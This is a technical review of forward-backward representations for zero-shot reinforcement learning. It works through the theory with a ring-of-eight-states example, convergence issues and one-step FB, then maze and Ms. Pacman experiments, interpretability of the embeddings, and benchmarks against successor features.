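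A continuous space has infinitely many states, so an exact solution needs infinitely many components. Neural networks can closely approximate any ordinary function, but Zheng and colleagues point out that this result concerns functions with finitely many inputs and outputs, while an exact F has an infinitely long input z. Touati and Ollivier's claim is consistent with this, since they say only that increasing d allows an arbitrarily good approximation. They also describe a way to relax the limit by adding to FᵀB a term that does not depend on the action, so that FᵀB has to represent only the differences between actions, which are all the policy needs.

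### What a finite d leaves out

Touati and Ollivier prove that if B is fixed and F is trained perfectly for it, the policy for a reward r is optimal for the decoded reward, which is the part of r that B can express. That policy's loss relative to the best policy for r is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between r and the decoded reward.

A reward that is uncorrelated with every component of B has a task vector of zero. F(s, a, 0)ᵀ0 is 0 for every action, so the predicted values give no basis for choosing between actions. Such rewards exist whenever d is smaller than the number of states. Zheng and colleagues use them to prove that the error in the predicted optimal value can be arbitrarily large. As they scale up such a reward, the prediction stays at 0 while the true value grows.

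The error can be made arbitrarily large by scaling up the reward, but it stays bounded relative to the reward's size. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies every error by 1,000 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The practical problem is that a zero vector contains no information about what the user wanted, so the agent's behaviour has nothing to do with the task.

Touati and colleagues conclude that FB and successor features share this limit, since both give exactly optimal policies only for a d-dimensional family of rewards. Unlike successor features, FB can use a larger d without anyone supplying more features. The limit assumes that features are the same for all tasks, so it does not cover the auto-regressive features discussed with the offline experiments, which vary by task.

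### A ring of eight states

An example from Touati and Ollivier shows how much two components can do. Eight states, numbered 0 to 7, form a ring, and in each state the agent can move one place down, stay, or move one place up. Let B place the states on a circle at intervals of 45 degrees:

B(s) = (cos 45°s, sin 45°s)

so that B(0) = (1, 0), B(2) = (0, 1) and B(6) = (0, −1). Let F(s, a) be the B of the state that the action leads to. To reach a goal g, the agent uses z = B(g), and the value of an action is the cosine of the angle between the next state and the goal. This is largest for the action that brings the agent closer to g. From state 7 with the goal at state 2, moving down gives −1, staying gives −0.71 and moving up gives 0, so the agent moves up through 0 and 1. At state 2, staying gives 1 and moving gives 0.71, so it stays. The same calculation works for every start and every goal.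 Two components are enough to reach all eight states, and they would be enough for a ring of any size.

For an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, 2n components suffice. Touati and colleagues give the same example for successor features, using sine and cosine as the features.

This pair is not an exact FB representation. F does not depend on z, and the product of F and B, which should be an expected number of visits, is negative for distant states. Navigation still works because the agent needs only the ranking of the actions. Touati and Ollivier also prove that if every task is to reach a single state, any B that assigns different vectors to different states is enough, given a suitable F, but they could not show that training finds such a solution.

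They stop at single goals. The following calculation extends their example and does not come from their paper. Put a reward of 1 at state 1 and another at state 3, and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the two embeddings is

B(1) + B(3) = (0.71, 0.71) + (−0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1.41)

which points in the same direction as B(2). The agent goes to state 2 and stays there, although state 2 has no reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts at state 0 collects 1 as it passes through state 1 and nothing afterwards. If it had stopped in state 1 it would have earned 10.

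Improving F would not help. With all states equally common in the data, the decoded reward is:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoded reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.35 | −0.25 |

The best policy for the decoded reward is to stay in state 2, so a perfectly trained F leads there too. The table also shows that a user can detect the failure before running the agent by decoding the vector, because the decoded reward is highest at state 2, which is not what the user asked for.

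Other rewards also share a vector. The vector for avoiding state 6, −B(6) = (0, 1), is the same as the vector for reaching state 2. Equal rewards at states 0 and 4 give B(0) + B(4) = 0, so the agent ignores both. B(2) can therefore encode "reach state 2", "stay away from state 6" or, after rescaling, "collect the rewards at 1 and 3". All three decode to the same reward, so nobody can tell from the vector alone which one the user meant.

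### Which numbers have a fixed meaning

State 0 does not have to be at (1, 0) in the ring. If we rotate the whole circle by 45 degrees, B(1) becomes (0, 1), and the vector (0, 1) now means "reach state 1" instead of "reach state 2". The agent behaves as before, as long as the user encodes goals with the rotated B.

Touati and Ollivier state the general rule. Take any invertible d × d matrix A. Replace B by AB and each task vector z by Az, and replace F by

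F′(s, a, z) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹F(s, a, A⁻¹z)

Every reward then leads to the same policy and the same Q-values, because A cancels in the products:

F′(s, a, Az)ᵀAB(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀA⁻¹AB(s′) = F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′)

A cancels in the decoded reward as well. C, the average of BBᵀ, becomes ACAᵀ, and (AB)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹Az = BᵀC⁻¹z.

Any such change therefore leaves the predicted visits, the Q-values and the decoded reward the same, but it alters the individual components. A finding that the seventh component of z rises with walking speed, for example, holds for only one set of weights.

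The orthonormality loss narrows this freedom. If C has to remain the identity, A can only be a rotation or a reflection. These preserve lengths and angles, so the angle between two task vectors is meaningful even though their individual components are not. When C is the identity, the dot product of two task vectors is the average over the data of the product of their decoded rewards. Two vectors at a small angle therefore represent similar rewards, though by the earlier argument not necessarily similar behaviour.

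For a single policy, ordering the components by how much of the successor measure each explains could also remove the remaining freedom. But FB uses one B for all policies, and Touati and Ollivier note that in general no single B does this for every policy.

The rule relates versions of the same solution. When d is small, two networks from separate training runs may differ by more than a rotation, because their B's may express different functions of the state. Even their decoded rewards for the same task can then differ.

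### The bias towards smooth rewards

When d is smaller than the number of states, FᵀB has to leave out part of the successor measure, and the loss determines which part. The successor measure is a table of expected visits, which can be written as a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Touati and Ollivier show that for a single policy the loss is smallest when FᵀB keeps the d strongest patterns.

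On the ring, the patterns are waves. Suppose the agent chooses among its three actions at random, the states are equally common in the data and γ is 0.9. Working out the strengths gives:

| Full waves around the ring | Components needed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same value everywhere) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 4 (alternating signs) | 1 | 0.77 |

The strongest pattern after the constant is the single wave, which consists of the sine and cosine from the navigation example. The constant does not help the agent choose between states. With five components, which cover up to two waves, the decoded reward for states 1 and 3 still peaks at state 2, because the two rewards cancel in the second wave. With seven components, it peaks at states 1 and 3. Separating the two states therefore depends on the third wave, which has a quarter of the strength of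 the single wave and is learned late in training that keeps the strongest patterns.

A slowly varying pattern changes little over one step, so it persists for many steps and contributes a lot to a discounted sum, while a rapidly varying pattern soon averages out. Touati and Ollivier therefore expect FB to capture long-range structure first and to blur local detail, as heatmaps from their maze experiments show. They regard this as a reasonable default, and their mathematics partly supports it. If B misses part of a reward, little value is lost when that part alternates in sign along the agent's path and so cancels over time. They do not claim a rigorous result for the full algorithm, where one B has to serve many policies. Touati and colleagues likewise write that a precise theoretical link between these patterns and performance on later tasks "is still lacking".

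Touati and colleagues explain why the successor measure is better to compress than the one-step dynamics. In a physical system the next state is close to the current one, so the one-step transition matrix is close to the identity. The identity's patterns all have equal strength, so no small d can approximate it well. Over many steps the differences between patterns grow, and in the long run only the constant pattern remains. The successor measure sums over all these time scales, so the strengths of its patterns are more spread out.

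Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* that the spread is often still too small in continuous environments. Many weak patterns remain, and they are hard to predict. When training uses the network's own predictions as targets, errors in these patterns feed into later updates. In a continuous four-room maze, raising d from 25 to 400 did not improve the agent's return, and it increased the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

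The proposed remedy is to have the agent repeat each action for k steps and to give F and B only the state at the end. A pattern that keeps 99% of its strength over one step keeps about 90% over ten, while one that keeps 90% over one step keeps only about 35%. Repetition therefore acts as a low-pass filter, suppressing patterns that fade quickly and leaving fewer for the d components to cover.

Azad and colleagues bound the error in the estimated optimal value by the sum of the value lost because the agent cannot change its action for k steps, the training error of F and B, and a term proportional to 1/(1 − γᵏ|λ|). Here |λ| measures how much of the strongest pattern left out by the d components remains after one repeated action. Repetition lowers |λ|, but the term never falls below a constant, so the bound explains the direction of the effect and not its size. The proof also requires patterns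 to fade when the agent repeats an action. Walls and random noise make them fade, but on the ring none do, because each action only shifts the states around.

The experiments covered three mazes and two tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. In the four-room maze, Azad and colleagues trained each agent for a million updates with five random seeds. Repeating actions about 5 to 10 times worked best, and more repetition made performance worse. A lower discount factor combined with repetition also did better than the usual high discount factor for a similar horizon. With γ = 0.95 per repeated action and k = 10 repetitions, the discount per original step is about 0.995, which extends the horizon from 20 steps to about 195.

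Azad and colleagues trained agents that gathered their own data, and they leave fixed datasets to future work. They also warn that repeating actions works poorly on tasks where the agent has to react immediately. Repetition makes the successor measure easier to fit by removing fine detail, so it cannot help the agent distinguish rewards that differ only in that detail.

### Whether training reaches a solution

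Training may not find a good F and B even if they exist. F defines the policies whose visits it predicts, so its target changes whenever F changes. Zheng and colleagues examine this circular dependency with a test and a proof.

Multiplying a reward by a positive number ν, or adding a constant ξ to it everywhere, does not change the best policy, but it changes the task vector from z_r to νz_r + ξE[B]. An exact F must therefore have the same value at both vectors, as long as the agent breaks ties between equally good actions in the same way. The test checks whether it does, which does not require knowing the exact solution. Failing proves that F is not exact, but an inexact F can also pass, as the one in the ring example does because it does not depend on z. Implementations that rescale z to a standard length satisfy the multiplication half of the test automatically, so only the added constant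 is left to check.

When an algorithm evaluates a fixed policy, each exact update reduces the distance between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous value. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the estimates converge to a single answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that the FB update does not always reduce distances this way. On the ring, reversing the sign of both F and B leaves every product F(s, a)ᵀB(s′) unchanged, so both versions give the same estimate of the successor measure. But with z = (0, 1), the original agent walks to state 2 and the reversed agent walks to state 6. The next update therefore gives two different estimates, and the distance between them has grown from zero.

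The standard proof of convergence therefore doesn't apply, but training may still converge. Zheng and colleagues call the question open and suggest other mathematical tools for studying it. They add that FB has many fixed points in any case, because rotating a solution gives another equally valid one.

They then trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could compute the successor measures and optimal values exactly. From the starting state, one action keeps the agent where it is, and the other two lead to separate states that it can never leave. After 100,000 updates, the error in the predicted density ratio had levelled off at about 0.04. The divergence between the learned and optimal policies was about 0.01, and the values missed the invariance test by about 0.0001. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that FB does not converge to an exact solution.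 But the figures are small in absolute terms, and they don't measure how much reward the agent lost.

### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues propose a variant that removes the circular dependency. One-step FB learns the successor measure of a single policy, the one that collected the data. It makes two changes to the representation loss:

- F takes only the state and action as input, without z.
- The next action in the loss comes from the dataset instead of from π_z.

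The target is now fixed. Zheng and colleagues show that an exact solution is the decomposition of the data policy's successor measure into patterns and strengths. A separate network still learns, for each z, a policy that chooses actions with a high F(s, a)ᵀz. An additional term keeps these actions close to those in the data. The user encodes rewards as before.

The product F(s, a)ᵀz now estimates the value of taking action a and then behaving like the data policy. Choosing the action with the highest estimate improves on the data policy once, which can fall short of the optimal policy that FB aims for. Suppose one door leads to a guaranteed reward of 1, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose between rewards of 3 and 0. If the data policy picked the 3 only one time in ten, the estimate for the second door is about 0.3, so the agent takes the first door, although the optimal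 policy would take the second and then choose the 3.

The change also limits what researchers can read from the embeddings, because in one-step FB the product F(s, a)ᵀB(s′) predicts where the data policy would go after action a, regardless of the task. They can still decode z into a reward, but the predicted visits no longer describe the policy the agent runs.

In the three-state environment, all the errors of one-step FB fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 updates. The claim that it converges with errors 100,000 times smaller than FB's comes from this result. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods have different targets, so each error measures the distance to a different solution. One-step FB has the easier problem, because it fits the visits of one fixed policy.

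They also compared the methods on ten groups of simulated tasks. The first four groups in the table come from ExORL, and the other six come from OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals with offline data. The scores are averages with standard deviations over eight random seeds, or four for tasks with image input, and are comparable only within a row.

| Tasks | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 400 ± 40 | 379 ± 26 |
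| Cheetah (running robot) | 271 ± 46 | 378 ± 56 |
| Quadruped (four-legged robot) | 246 ± 31 | 645 ± 15 |
| Jaco (robot arm) | 10 ± 4 | 22 ± 4 |
| Antmaze, large | 25 ± 5 | 30 ± 9 |
| Antmaze, with teleports | 16 ± 8 | 11 ± 6 |
| Cube | 2 ± 1 | 3 ± 2 |
| Scene | 6 ± 4 | 8 ± 2 |
| Cube, from images | 12 ± 3 | 14 ± 3 |
| Scene, from images | 13 ± 2 | 16 ± 4 |

One-step FB had the higher average in eight of the ten groups. The abstract gives the average gain as 24%, but the caption of the results table gives a factor of 1.4, which matches the 1.43 average of the ten ratios. Much of that gain comes from the quadruped and the robot arm. The ratios for the other eight groups average 1.18, and in most of those groups the difference is no larger than the variation between seeds. Giving up repeated policy improvement did not hurt on these tasks, and it helped a great deal on a few. The results do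 not show whether better convergence caused the gains, because one-step FB also solves a different problem.

ICVF still beat both versions on the walker tasks, scoring 619, and HILP beat them on the cube tasks without images, scoring 30. Zheng and colleagues suggest that results on goal-reaching tasks are weak because a reward at a single goal reduces the task vector to the backward embedding of one state, whereas ICVF and HILP explicitly learn how far each state is from a goal.

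## Experiments in mazes and games: embeddings used as goals

The theorems assume better networks than anyone can train, so experiments are needed to show how well the embeddings work as goals. Touati and Ollivier ran the first such experiments in the paper that introduced FB. Their tests covered two mazes, a simulated robot arm and a video game, and used the backward embedding of a state as the code for reaching that state.

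### The four environments

The discrete maze is an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms. A state is a list of 121 numbers, with a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. The continuous maze is a square with sides of length 1. Each move covers a distance of 0.1 plus a little random noise, and a move that would cross an interior wall has no effect. The networks receive the position as 441 numbers, one for each point of a fixed 21 × 21 grid, and each number is large when the agent is near its point.

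In FetchReach, a simulated robot arm has to move its gripper to a point in space. In Ms. Pacman, the agent receives four greyscale screen images and repeats each action for 12 frames. The episode ends when a monster catches the agent.

F always takes the full state, but B takes only part of it in two of the environments:

| Environment | State given to F | Input to B | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete maze | cell | cell | 0.99 |
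| Continuous maze | position | position | 0.99 |
| FetchReach | 10 joint positions and velocities | gripper position | 0.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | screen images | (x, y) of the character | 0.9 |

A full run took 800,000 gradient steps over 800 epochs, and Touati and Ollivier repeated each run with three random seeds. The agent collected its own data as it trained, up to 4 million transitions in the discrete maze and 2 million in FetchReach and Ms. Pacman. In the mazes it moved at random. In the other two environments it picked a random z and followed that policy, taking a random action one time in five. These agents could always gather more data, so the results do not show how well FB works with a small fixed dataset.

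### Reaching a single goal

Touati and Ollivier compared forward-backward representations with a goal-oriented version of DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict Q-values. The goal-oriented version takes the goal as an extra input and learns from a reward of 1 for reaching it. Because the agent rarely receives this reward, they added hindsight experience replay (HER) in Ms. Pacman. HER relabels an episode that missed its goal as if the goal had been a state the agent did reach, so even failed attempts contain rewards.

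In the discrete maze, the score was the policy's discounted reward as a share of the best possible, averaged over all starting states. In the other environments, it was the success rate, meaning the share of attempts in which the agent came within a set distance of the goal. Each training epoch ended with a test on 20 random goals. The final test used 1,000 random goals in the continuous maze and FetchReach, and every goal in the discrete maze and Ms. Pacman.

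Touati and Ollivier report that FB improved as d increased, matched the goal-oriented baseline at the best d, and needed no more data than the baseline. In Ms. Pacman, DQN failed completely without HER, and FB learned faster than DQN with HER.

These measurements cover many goals and support the claim that a user can turn a known goal into a vector. B(g) worked about as well as the goal input of a network trained only to reach goals, although FB had trained without any goal rewards. The experiments did not test whether an observer could work out the goal from an unlabelled vector.

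In the mazes, FB trained on data from random movement, while the DQN agent followed its own policy most of the time. This weakens the comparison, because the methods differed in data as well as algorithm. In Ms. Pacman, the models with d = 50 and d = 100 trained for only 200 epochs, and the d = 100 model used a fifth of the usual learning rate. Their lower scores may partly reflect shorter training, so the clearest evidence for the effect of d comes from the other three environments. The paper also gives the number of goals in Ms. Pacman as 148 in the text and 184 in a caption, which looks like two swapped digits.

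### Stopping next to the goal

In the discrete maze, performance dropped at d = 25, and the agent often stopped next to its goal. Touati and Ollivier show heatmaps of the highest predicted value in each cell, max over a of F(s, a, z)ᵀz, for the same goal at d = 25 and d = 75. The values are visibly more spread out at d = 25. The bias towards smooth rewards causes this. The cell beside the goal decodes to nearly the same reward as the goal itself, so the agent gains almost nothing by taking the last step.

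The scoring in this maze makes the error look large. The reward is 1 only in the exact goal cell, so an agent that crosses three rooms and stops one cell short scores the same as one that never moved. A success rate with a distance threshold could count that behaviour as a success. The drop therefore shows a loss of precision, and the agent still reaches the right part of the maze.

Three years later, Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (*Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, 2024) treated this blurring as a core limitation of FB and tried to remove it by letting some components of B depend on the components of z already computed. This raised scores for precise goal-reaching with the Jaco robot arm by about 15%. The overall effect was moderate, and Cetin and colleagues concluded that limited expressivity was probably not FB's main limitation in the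 environments they tested.

### Combining goals

Touati and Ollivier also gave the agent three tasks that involve more than one state, with task vectors built by adding and subtracting embeddings.

| Task | Task vector | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one goal | B(g) | scores over many goals, three seeds, compared with DQN |
| Reach a goal and avoid forbidden states | B(g) − λ times the sum of B over the forbidden states | example trajectories, value maps for the mazes |
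| Reach the nearer of two equal goals | B(g₁) + B(g₂) | example trajectories, value maps for the mazes |
| Choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away | weighted sum of the two embeddings | example trajectories, value maps for the mazes |

The plotted agents went around the forbidden areas, walked to the closer of the two goals and were not distracted by the small reward. In the Ms. Pacman run with forbidden positions, the character took a longer route than necessary to its target because a monster appeared on the direct path. The task vector contained no information about monsters and stayed the same throughout. The detour came from F, which receives the current screen and predicts where the character can still reach.

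In the ring of eight states, two components merged the goals at 1 and 3 into one goal at 2. The two-goal task checks for the same failure in the continuous maze. There, the map of predicted values has two separate areas of attraction, one around each goal, so the trained B kept the goals apart. It did so because it had many more components.

Whether the agent should prefer the distant reward depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in the mazes, a reward 20 steps further away loses about 18% of its value, so it only has to be about 1.2 times as large to be the better choice. With γ = 0.9, as in Ms. Pacman, it has to be about 8 times as large. A trajectory that ends at the large reward is therefore correct only for certain reward sizes and distances, so a single plot is weak evidence.

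Touati and Ollivier call the results for all three tasks qualitative and report no success rates. One good trajectory shows that the combined vector can work, but not how often it works or how close two goals can be before the agent confuses them. They could easily have measured this in the mazes, for example by drawing 1,000 random pairs of goals and counting how often the agent went to the nearer one.

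Even so, the trajectories show that the sum of two embeddings led to sensible behaviour for the sum of the two rewards, as the theory predicts. The single-goal scores do not test this. A goal-reaching network could in principle treat its goal input as an arbitrary label, and the sum of two labels would then mean nothing. Training had prepared F for summed embeddings by using random vectors from the whole space, not only the embeddings of single states.

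### Pictures of the embeddings

Touati and Ollivier plotted F and B with t-SNE to see what they had learned. t-SNE maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. In the continuous maze, the plots group states on the same side of a wall and separate them from those on the other side. The walls appear as large dents in the cloud of points, and smaller dents reflect how many steps it takes to get past a wall. The plots of the discrete maze show the four rooms and their doors, and those of Ms. Pacman show the loops of the corridors.

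The discrete maze gives the clearest evidence. Its input is a list with a single 1, which doesn't indicate which cells are neighbours, so the rooms in the plot must have come from the transitions. The continuous maze is also convincing, since the embeddings separate points on either side of a thin wall even though their inputs are similar. The plot of B in Ms. Pacman is much weaker evidence, because B's input is the character's position, and plotting the positions alone would already show the corridors. The plot of F is more informative, because F had to extract the layout from screen images.

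Goals that are close together in a plot of B have similar embeddings, so the agent may confuse them. The plots suggest that it confuses goals in the same room much more than goals on opposite sides of a wall, but they do not test this.

t-SNE has limits that matter for interpretation. It works from the distances between vectors, which do not depend on the arbitrary rotation in each training run, so the plots cannot show what any single component of B represents. The method also distorts larger distances, so the width of a gap does not measure how far apart two rooms are. Touati and Ollivier gave no number for the match, such as the correlation between distances in B and the number of steps between states. They attribute the wide spread of the points for B in the discrete maze to the orthonormality loss, so some of what a plot shows comes from the training method and not from the maze.

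Most of the plots of F use z = 0, which makes the softened policy act at random, so they show where a randomly moving agent goes. Touati and Ollivier also plotted F for several other values of z in the continuous maze. All the plotted environments have a recognisable two-dimensional layout. FetchReach, whose state has 10 dimensions, has no such plot, and it is not obvious what a correct one would look like.

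### How the input of B makes vectors readable

In Ms. Pacman, the embeddings were readable partly because the experiment's designers restricted B to the character's coordinates. They took these from an interface that reads the game's memory, so the network did not have to find the character on the screen.

The decoded reward of any z, even a random one, therefore depends only on two coordinates, and a researcher can draw it as a heatmap over the screen. Without the restriction, it could depend on any detail of four screen images, and no single picture would show it in full.

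But the map shows only the reward. The character has to avoid monsters to reach most positions, and it does so because being caught ends the episode and prevents any further visits to the goal. F encodes this avoidance, so a reader who decodes the vector correctly will learn where the character is heading but not what detours it will make.

Restricting B's inputs requires less feature design than successor features do, because the designer only chooses which variables matter and B learns functions of them. It still prevents the model from representing some rewards. In FetchReach, for example, the model cannot represent a reward for moving the gripper slowly, because B never receives a speed. And because the designer chose B's inputs, the good results in Ms. Pacman do not show that B would learn to find the character's position from screen images.

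### Probes, sparse codes and interventions

Researchers who study language models have several standard ways to find out what a learned vector represents. A probe is a simple model, usually a linear regression, that predicts a named quantity from the vector. A sparse dictionary rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. In an intervention, the researcher changes the vector along one direction and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied probes or sparse dictionaries to F, B or z in an FB model.

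Encoding a quantity as a reward and then decoding it already amounts to a linear regression on the components of B, so a linear probe of B would need no new tools. To test whether B contains a robot's speed, a researcher could encode speed as a reward over the stored states, decode the resulting vector and measure how well the decoded values match the true speeds. Repeating the test for a list of named quantities would show which of them the model can represent, and the results would not depend on how the embedding is rotated.

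Touati and Ollivier's combined goals are a simple kind of intervention, since subtracting the embedding of a forbidden state changed the route as expected. They knew beforehand what each direction meant because they had computed it from a state. Nobody seems to have started from an unlabelled direction in z and worked out its meaning. *BFM-Zero* (2025) changes task vectors on a real humanoid robot, but to improve performance rather than to explain the directions it finds.

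*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to inspecting z. Bobrin and colleagues trained FB in a grid world where the walls and doors move between episodes and the agent cannot observe the layout. In one fixed state, they drew many random task vectors and coloured each by the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. When FB had trained on a single layout, the same action scored highest for most vectors. When it had trained on a mixture of layouts, the highest-scoring action varied between vectors, and the resulting policy was poor in every layout. They attribute this to interference, which arises because F averages over the futures of different layouts.

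The colours show only which action a vector selects in one state, not the whole goal it represents. Random vectors represent many different rewards. If they still select the same action, it is probably because most places worth reaching lie beyond the same door.

To reduce the interference, Bobrin and colleagues gave F an additional vector that summarises the current layout, and sampled each layout's task vectors from a region around that vector. After training, the task vectors of different layouts formed separate clusters. As with the coordinates in Ms. Pacman, much of this structure came from the design, because the sampling rule already placed the task vectors near their layout's summary.

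*Sparse-TD-JEPA* (Nakshbandi, An and Du, 2026) adds a sparsity penalty to TD-JEPA, a related method that learns successor features by training a network to predict its own future embeddings. It scales each state's embedding to a fixed length and penalises the sum of the absolute values of its components, which at that length is smallest when a few components are large and the rest are near zero. Unlike the orthonormality loss, this penalty changes when the embedding rotates, so it favours particular axes and could in principle give individual components stable meanings.

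In a maze with a four-legged robot, Nakshbandi and colleagues found that the original method's decoded reward was high across almost the whole room that contained the goal, which resembles the blurring in the FB maze. With the penalty, it peaked at the goal and fell off towards the edges of the room. They also measured how well the decoded reward tracked the distance to the goal or, in tasks without a goal position, the true reward. With the penalty, it tracked these significantly better in six of nine groups of tasks, over nearly the whole range of sample sizes used to compute z. In one of the other three groups, a puzzle, neither version tracked them at all.

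These results concern the reward as a whole. Nakshbandi and colleagues point out that sparse embeddings do not guarantee that different states use the same components for the same purpose. They leave it to future work to determine what individual components encode and to apply the penalty to other methods.

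## Benchmarks against hand-designed and separately learned features

A designer who wants each component of a task vector to have a fixed meaning can write the cumulants by hand, like the quantities of goods in the factory example, instead of learning B. The agent then covers only rewards that are weighted sums of those cumulants. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the design work and this restriction as two shortcomings of successor features that FB addresses. For networks of practical size, FB removes only the design work, because a finite d still limits it to rewards that are weighted sums of the components of B.

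### Coordinates as features

Touati and colleagues point out that successor features built on the coordinates (x, y) of a point moving around a square room cannot learn to reach goals, even though the coordinates give its exact position. These features cover only rewards of the form ax + by. Such a reward is a tilted plane, so its highest point is always at a wall.

For example, in a room centred at (0, 0) with walls at −1 and 1 and data spread evenly over the floor, the regression for a goal at (0.5, 0.5) gives x and y equal positive weights. The decoded reward is proportional to x + y, so the agent walks past the goal to the corner at (1, 1). A goal at (0.25, 0.25) gives the same direction and sends the agent to the same corner. A goal at the centre gives two weights of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. The agent therefore cannot go to a chosen point, even though both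 components of z have clear meanings.

Four features solve the problem, namely the sine and cosine of an x-angle of 90x degrees and of a y-angle of 90y degrees. If the weights are the goal's features, the reward at any position is the cosine of the difference between the position's and the goal's x-angles, plus the cosine of the difference between their y-angles. For the goal at (0.5, 0.5), the reward is 2 at the goal, 1.41 at the centre and at the corner (1, 1), and −1.41 at the opposite corner. Three hand-designed features, x, y and x² + y², can also work. With weights 2a, 2b and −1, their weighted sum is a constant minus the squared distance to the goal (a, b).

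Hand-designed features can therefore express "be at this point", but only if the designer knows in advance that users will ask for it and that coordinates alone are not enough. FB requires less foresight from the designer to use the same knowledge. In Ms. Pacman, the designers only had to choose the coordinates as the input to B, without having to add features such as their sines or squares.

### Ten kinds of learned features

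Touati and colleagues also ran the first large comparison of FB with successor features. They trained features with ten different objectives and learned successor features on top of each set, but did not include hand-designed features. All the methods used the same networks for F (or ψ) and the policy. They set the shared hyperparameters by hand on one robot and one dataset and did not tune each method separately.

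The agents trained offline on data collected by three exploration algorithms, RND, APS and Proto. The 13 tasks spanned four simulated environments. One task was to reach 20 goals in a maze, and the other 12 were movements such as walking, running, flipping and jumping, four each for a two-legged walker, a "cheetah" and a quadruped. Touati and colleagues ran every combination of method, task and dataset with ten random seeds. They expressed each result as a percentage of the score of offline TD3, an ordinary agent trained on the same data with only that task's rewards.

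On average, FB reached 81% of offline TD3's performance, and 85% on the RND data. Successor features with Laplacian features, which change slowly along the agent's path, came second with 74%. Touati and colleagues found that only these two methods performed consistently well across tasks and datasets.

The raw scores on the RND data show where the other methods failed. The maximum score is 1,000, and each of the three robot columns averages the published scores for four tasks.

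| Features | Training objective | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | none | 9 | 258 | 230 | 685 |
| Autoencoder | reconstruct the state | 4 | 422 | 277 | 536 |
| Inverse curiosity | recover the action between two successive states | 4 | 511 | 350 | 198 |
| Transition model | predict the next state | 8 | 527 | 267 | 702 |
| Latent transition model | predict the features of the next state | 8 | 76 | 289 | 610 |
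| Contrastive | bring together states from the same trajectory | 736 | 117 | 357 | 332 |
| Low-rank transitions | factorise the one-step transition probabilities | 759 | 640 | 13 | 403 |
| Low-rank successor measure | factorise the successor measure of the data policy | 532 | 621 | 255 | 663 |
| Laplacian | change slowly along trajectories | 707 | 613 | 242 | 505 |
| FB | factorise the successor measures of all the policies π_z | 710 | 654 | 513 | 606 |

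The tenth method, the diversity objective of APS, is missing from the table because it can train only on data it collects itself. It did poorly as a zero-shot method, although the other methods did about as well with its data as with the RND data.

Five methods scored almost nothing in the maze, and Touati and colleagues trace this to the problem with coordinates. A maze state consists of a position and a velocity. A network that only has to reconstruct or predict such states can do so perfectly by copying them, so training doesn't push it to learn anything like a sine or cosine. To check this, they measured the share of the d directions in which the features varied noticeably. It was between 15% and 38% for the five failing methods and 100% for the other five, including FB.

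But using a high share of the directions does not explain success everywhere. On the quadruped, the transition model's features varied in only 15% of the directions, yet it had the highest score. A few directions are enough if the rewards users ask for lie in them. Touati and colleagues also warn that forcing features to use every direction would not solve the problem, since a network could keep the coordinates and fill the other directions with irrelevant detail.

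The paper gives separate reasons for the weaknesses of the methods that did well in the maze. The low-rank transition method, which scored 13 on the cheetah, has to compress one-step dynamics, which compress badly in physical systems. The contrastive method samples future states from recorded trajectories, which may make its estimates noisy. It scored 736 in the maze on the RND data but 12 and 19 on the other two datasets.

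Whether FB is "consistently good" also depends on the environment and dataset. Random features beat FB on the quadruped. Laplacian features scored less than half as much as FB on the cheetah with the RND data, but almost the same with the APS data, and they beat FB 571 to 326 in the maze with the Proto data. The percentages are relative to offline TD3, which did badly on the quadruped with the Proto data, making some methods look better than they were. All four environments were small and deterministic.

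Touati and colleagues made t-SNE plots of the maze features, like those in the earlier FB experiments. The autoencoder and transition model features produced recognisable pictures of the maze, but agents using them could not reach goals in it. The Laplacian features produced no recognisable picture, yet agents using them reached goals well. A plot that resembles the maze is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use the embeddings as goals.

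Touati and colleagues also trained an agent only to reach single states, unlike FB, with a learned embedding for each goal. They then computed task vectors for other rewards as FB does, by averaging reward times embedding. This agent reached 84% of offline TD3's performance in the maze and 62% on the quadruped, but 17% on the walker and 2% on the cheetah. The embeddings worked for single goals but not for the dense rewards of a running robot.

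### Why Laplacian features come close

The Laplacian objective penalises the squared distance between the features of successive states, |φ(s) − φ(s₁)|², and adds the same orthonormality loss that FB applies to B. Features that satisfy both terms change as slowly as possible along the agent's path while remaining uncorrelated. On the ring of eight states, these features are the slow sine and cosine waves that were enough to reach every state.

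The Laplacian objective needs only pairs of successive states, not Q-values or policies. But it penalizes a transition from s to s₁ the same as one from s₁ to s, so it ignores the direction of time. FB's two embeddings can represent that a robot falls over more easily than it gets up, but a single set of features cannot. Successor features built on Laplacian features recover some of this directional information, because ψ is trained on transitions in their true direction.

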